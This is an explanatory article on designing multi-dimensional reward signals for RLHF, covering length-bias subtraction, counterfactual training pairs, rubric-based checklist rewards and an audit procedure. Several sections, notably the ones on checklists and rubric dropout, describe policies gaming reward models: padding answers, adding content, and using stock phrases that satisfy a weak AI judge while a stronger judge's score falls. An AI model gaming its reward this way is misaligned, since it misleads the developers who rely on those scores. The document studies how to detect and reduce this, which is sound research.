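The simplest remedy is to use only the overall score. For HelpSteer2, this loses little on typical answers, and the single-output reward model did about as well as the five-output one on RewardBench. Wang and colleagues also trained a model directly on pairs ranked by helpfulness alone, which raised its TruthfulQA score from 60.3% to 63.2%. They attribute the gain to the close correlation between helpfulness and correctness. This correlation is a good reason to expect the shortcut to work until training produces answers that look more helpful than they are correct.

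A developer could merge scores that nearly duplicate each other while keeping the distinct ones. For example, they could average helpfulness and correctness into one score, put it on the same scale as coherence, and choose a weight for each. The weights would then set the balance between the two scores, whereas at present helpfulness and correctness together account for 91% of the reward's variance. The average would be only slightly more reliable than either score alone, because helpfulness and correctness share some of their errors.

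Developers can also adjust the weights for correlations between items. A simple scheme divides each item's weight by the sum of its correlations with every item, including itself, so that four exact copies together count as one. A more drastic scheme transforms the scores so that they are uncorrelated. For helpfulness and correctness, this would stretch the difference between the two scores nearly six times as much as their sum. HelpSteer2 gives no evidence that raters can measure that difference reliably, so the transformation would mostly reward noise. Both schemes also treat qualities that really do occur together as duplicates. If accurate answers also tend to be complete, a developer may still want to reward both qualities at full weight.

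### Subtracting length

Some dimensions are a nuisance, and a developer wants to remove their influence from the others. The developers of ArmoRM, Wang and colleagues, found that most of its 19 outputs were highly correlated with verbosity. Before combining them, they adjusted each output r_i:

r_i′ = r_i − λ_i × r_verbosity,

choosing each λ_i so that the adjusted score had no correlation with verbosity on a reference set. They used rank correlation and UltraFeedback's answers. With ordinary correlation, the formula would be

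λ_i = correlation of r_i with verbosity × (standard deviation of r_i / standard deviation of verbosity).

The size of the penalty therefore depends on the reference set. For helpfulness, λ is 0.27 using the human ratings in HelpSteer and 0.10 using those in HelpSteer2, so an extra point of verbosity would incur nearly three times the penalty under the older dataset.

If longer answers are better partly because they are more complete, the subtraction also penalises completeness, because it removes the whole correlation and not just the part due to padding. The correlation is zero only on average over the reference answers. ArmoRM's main results don't include a version without the correction, so they don't show how much it helps.

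*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence for the general idea. The method finds the direction in a reward model's features that varies with an attribute such as length, confidence or flattery of the user, then subtracts part of that direction from the weights of the final layer. It subtracts the amount that changes the scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on ordinary preferences within a fixed limit. For each new dataset, it picks the attributes that most affect the scores there, without using data on which answers people preferred.

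The edits raised average accuracy across five reward models from 52.5% to 60.8% on the hard comparisons in RM-Bench. On a set of human preferences in which style and preference conflict, accuracy rose from 32.8% to 50.8%, a large gain that still leaves it close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

Liu and colleagues also trained two small language models using the original and edited versions of one of the reward models. With the original rewards, Qwen3-4B's average answer grew from 274 to 331 words, while its quality score from an independent AI judge barely moved, from 4.24 to 4.29 out of 10. With the edited rewards, its answers averaged 285 words and scored 4.53. For a Llama model, quality was the same with both rewards, and the edit only made the answers shorter and less flattering.

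Both methods need a list of nuisances. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid needing this list in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* by splitting the features into a part that predicts preferences and a part that doesn't. But the preferences still supervise the split, so a feature that impressed every rater would probably end up in the part that the reward uses.

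### Separate labels and thresholds

A developer can collect labels for safety and factual accuracy from separate raters or from a fact-check, so that one rater's liking for an answer can't raise every score. These labels must cover the same kinds of prompt as the other scores. In Anthropic's data, helpfulness and harmlessness each have their own type of prompt. Siththaranjan and colleagues added artificial labels for the missing combinations in 2024. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then varied how often the objective matched the type of prompt, and their results show why the labels need this coverage.

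When each objective always appeared with the same type of prompt, as in the original data, all three designs scored below 55% accuracy on the combinations of objective and prompt type missing from that data. The models had apparently learned to connect each objective with a type of prompt. Mixing the prompts helped all three designs. Giving each objective its own output worked better than using a single output with the objective specified, and training the shared features to hide the objective helped further.

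Even with separate labels, a high score on one quality can make up for a low score on another when the scores are summed. A threshold prevents this. For example, the reward could equal the helpfulness score if correctness is at least 3 and the answer passes a safety check, and zero otherwise. This rule would give zero to the pleasing but false answer that HelpSteer2's formula scores as highly as an accurate answer of little use.

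Thresholds have drawbacks too. An answer just below the threshold gets the same reward as a terrible one, and if every answer to a hard prompt fails, the model learns nothing from that prompt. If the score is noisy, many borderline answers will also be misclassified. Most importantly, training will favour whatever errors the check misses. If a correctness score follows the writer's tone, confident errors would pass, so the check has to rest on separate evidence.

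### Training pairs that change one quality

Another approach is to repair the training data. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, present Crome, which adds two kinds of artificial comparison to UltraFeedback:

1. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse and leave the rest alone. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.
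2. The method attaches a pair of answers to an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither answers the new question, so the reward model learns to ignore differences such as length and polish.

A good test of an AI judge also needs both sensitivity and invariance. In the researchers' experiments, the one-quality edits worked less well without the ties.

The table shows RewardBench accuracy for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model trained with the Bradley–Terry formula. RRM is an earlier method that adds comparisons with answers to other questions.

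| Category | Standard training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.3 | 97.2 | 96.3 |
| Chat-Hard | 58.9 | 69.2 | 65.8 |
| Safety | 69.3 | 73.1 | 84.1 |
| Reasoning | 91.2 | 94.4 | 95.7 |
| Average | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 |

Crome's advantage over RRM comes mostly from safety, and it did worse than RRM on Chat-Hard. Crome also did well when a Gemma model wrote many answers to each prompt and the reward model picked the one it scored highest, which gives errors in the reward more chance to affect the choice. When the reward models picked from 32 answers, GPT-4 preferred Crome's pick for 44.8% of prompts and the standard reward model's for 21.9%.

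The rewrites are the weak point because they can change features other than the intended one, as Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a model asked to remove a false claim may also tidy the prose. The ties are meant to cancel the effect of these unintended changes. Crome offers a more robust overall reward, but it produces a single score rather than a profile of strengths and weaknesses.

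### Long checklists

Many developers now replace a few broad scores with a checklist written for each prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats a task with one checkable answer as a checklist with a single item. For longer checklists, the reward is usually the weighted share of items that an AI judge marks as satisfied.

Duplicate items are easy to miss in this format. Suppose a checklist for a medical question gives 3 points for the correct dose, and 1 point each for clear language, good organisation, a logical structure and being easy to follow. The correct dose has the largest weight, but a tidy answer with the wrong dose gets 4 of the 7 points, while an untidy answer with the right dose gets 3. If the developer merges the four tidiness items into one worth 1 point, the scores become 1 and 3 out of 4. When items overlap, an answer also loses points repeatedly for the same fault, so one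 badly organised paragraph could lower the score more than the wrong dose.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls the underlying problem compensation, meaning that an answer can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones. It examines an alternative in which criteria are grouped and an answer gets credit only if it meets every criterion in the group. Grouping the four tidiness items would stop them from counting four times, but one small lapse would lose all the credit for tidiness.

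*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) uses a graph of which criteria depend on which. For instance, an answer that names the wrong disease might lose some of its credit for explaining the treatment. Yazdani and colleagues treat all the verdicts as evidence of one underlying quality. With a small Qwen model, their method satisfied 1.7 points more of the criteria than an ordinary sum did, and 2.8 to 5.6 points more of the hard ones in medicine and science. Methods like this normally assume that the verdicts are independent once the quality is known. Four copies of one item violate that assumption and would count as four pieces of evidence, so duplicates are still worth merging first.

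Checklists also tend to reward adding content. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorted 12,956 checklist items from 500 prompts and found that 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should contain and 8.6% to things it should avoid. During training, the share of items satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for things to contain and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for things to avoid.

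Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) give the clearest picture of a long training run in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science checklists, with the cheap GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded answers to a separate benchmark. For the largest model on medical questions, both scores rose at first, but Sonnet's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. On science questions, Sonnet's score fell 21.5 points from its peak.

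A judge's generosity alone could not make the two scores move in opposite directions. The researchers attribute the divergence to stock phrases and formats that satisfy generic items, such as "well-organized", on every prompt. The stronger judge is also a language model and may share some of the weaker one's biases, so the true decline could be larger.

Their remedy is to drop a random 30% to 50% of the items at each training step, dropping the same items for every answer to a prompt. This works less well when items are duplicated, because if three items repeat one requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. A version called Block Dropout therefore drops items with similar wording together.

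Late in training, dropping about half the items raised the average score that the stronger judge gave the large model from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science. Block Dropout improved the scores further. But the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, so stopping early would have helped more if the developer could use the stronger judge to find the right moment.

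Dropping items at random doesn't change how much duplicates count on average, so the tidy answer with the wrong dose would still score higher. Grouping items by wording also misses duplicates that the judge creates. If a favourable impression leads the judge to tick both "cites evidence" and "states the correct dose", the two items act as duplicates even though their wording has little in common, and this can only be detected from the scores.

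### An audit before training

A designer can check a rubric with a few hundred answers and two independent raters, such as a person and an AI judge.

1. **Re-rate a sample.** Take about 400 answers from the model that is going to be trained, at least two per prompt, and include some that the current reward scores very highly. Both raters score every dimension without seeing each other's scores.
2. **Compare correlations within and between raters.** Use the differences between answers to the same prompt. If correctness and clarity correlate much more strongly within a rater than between raters, private impressions are tying them together. If two raters agree no better on correctness than one rater's correctness agrees with the other's clarity, the two dimensions hold no separate information. With 400 independent observations, a correlation near 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.05, so small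 gaps need a larger sample.
3. **Test the difference scores.** For each rater, subtract correctness from clarity, then correlate the two raters' results. A value near zero means that the profiles are mostly noise.
4. **Change one quality.** Put a false fact into some well-written answers, and tangle the prose of some accurate ones. Check that the right score falls, that the others stay put, and that the combined reward falls too. This step can reveal impressions that both raters share, which the correlations can't.
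5. **Try several sets of weights.** Generate many answers per prompt and find each reward's favourite. Where the favourites differ, ask an expert which is better. A high correlation between the rewards over the whole sample is no substitute for this step.

The results lead to a decision for each dimension:

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| Raters agree on the differences, and edits move only the intended score | Keep it |
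| Raters can't agree on the differences, and the definitions overlap | Merge it with its near-copy |
| The definitions differ, but an edit to one quality also moves the other score | Re-collect it from separate raters or an outside check |
| Nearly every answer gets the same score | Add more varied answers and test again |

As an exception, the designer should keep a separate check on safety and factual accuracy even if they almost always agree with the overall score, because the rare disagreements are where mistakes do the most harm. Helpfulness and correctness would fall in the second row based on HelpSteer2's published figures, and a designer who cares about facts would replace the correctness ratings with a fact-check. Coherence belongs in the last row until the sample contains more muddled answers.

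The audit needs repeating on new answers the model writes during training. The model learns from the scores on these answers, and the correlations in the original sample may no longer hold for them.
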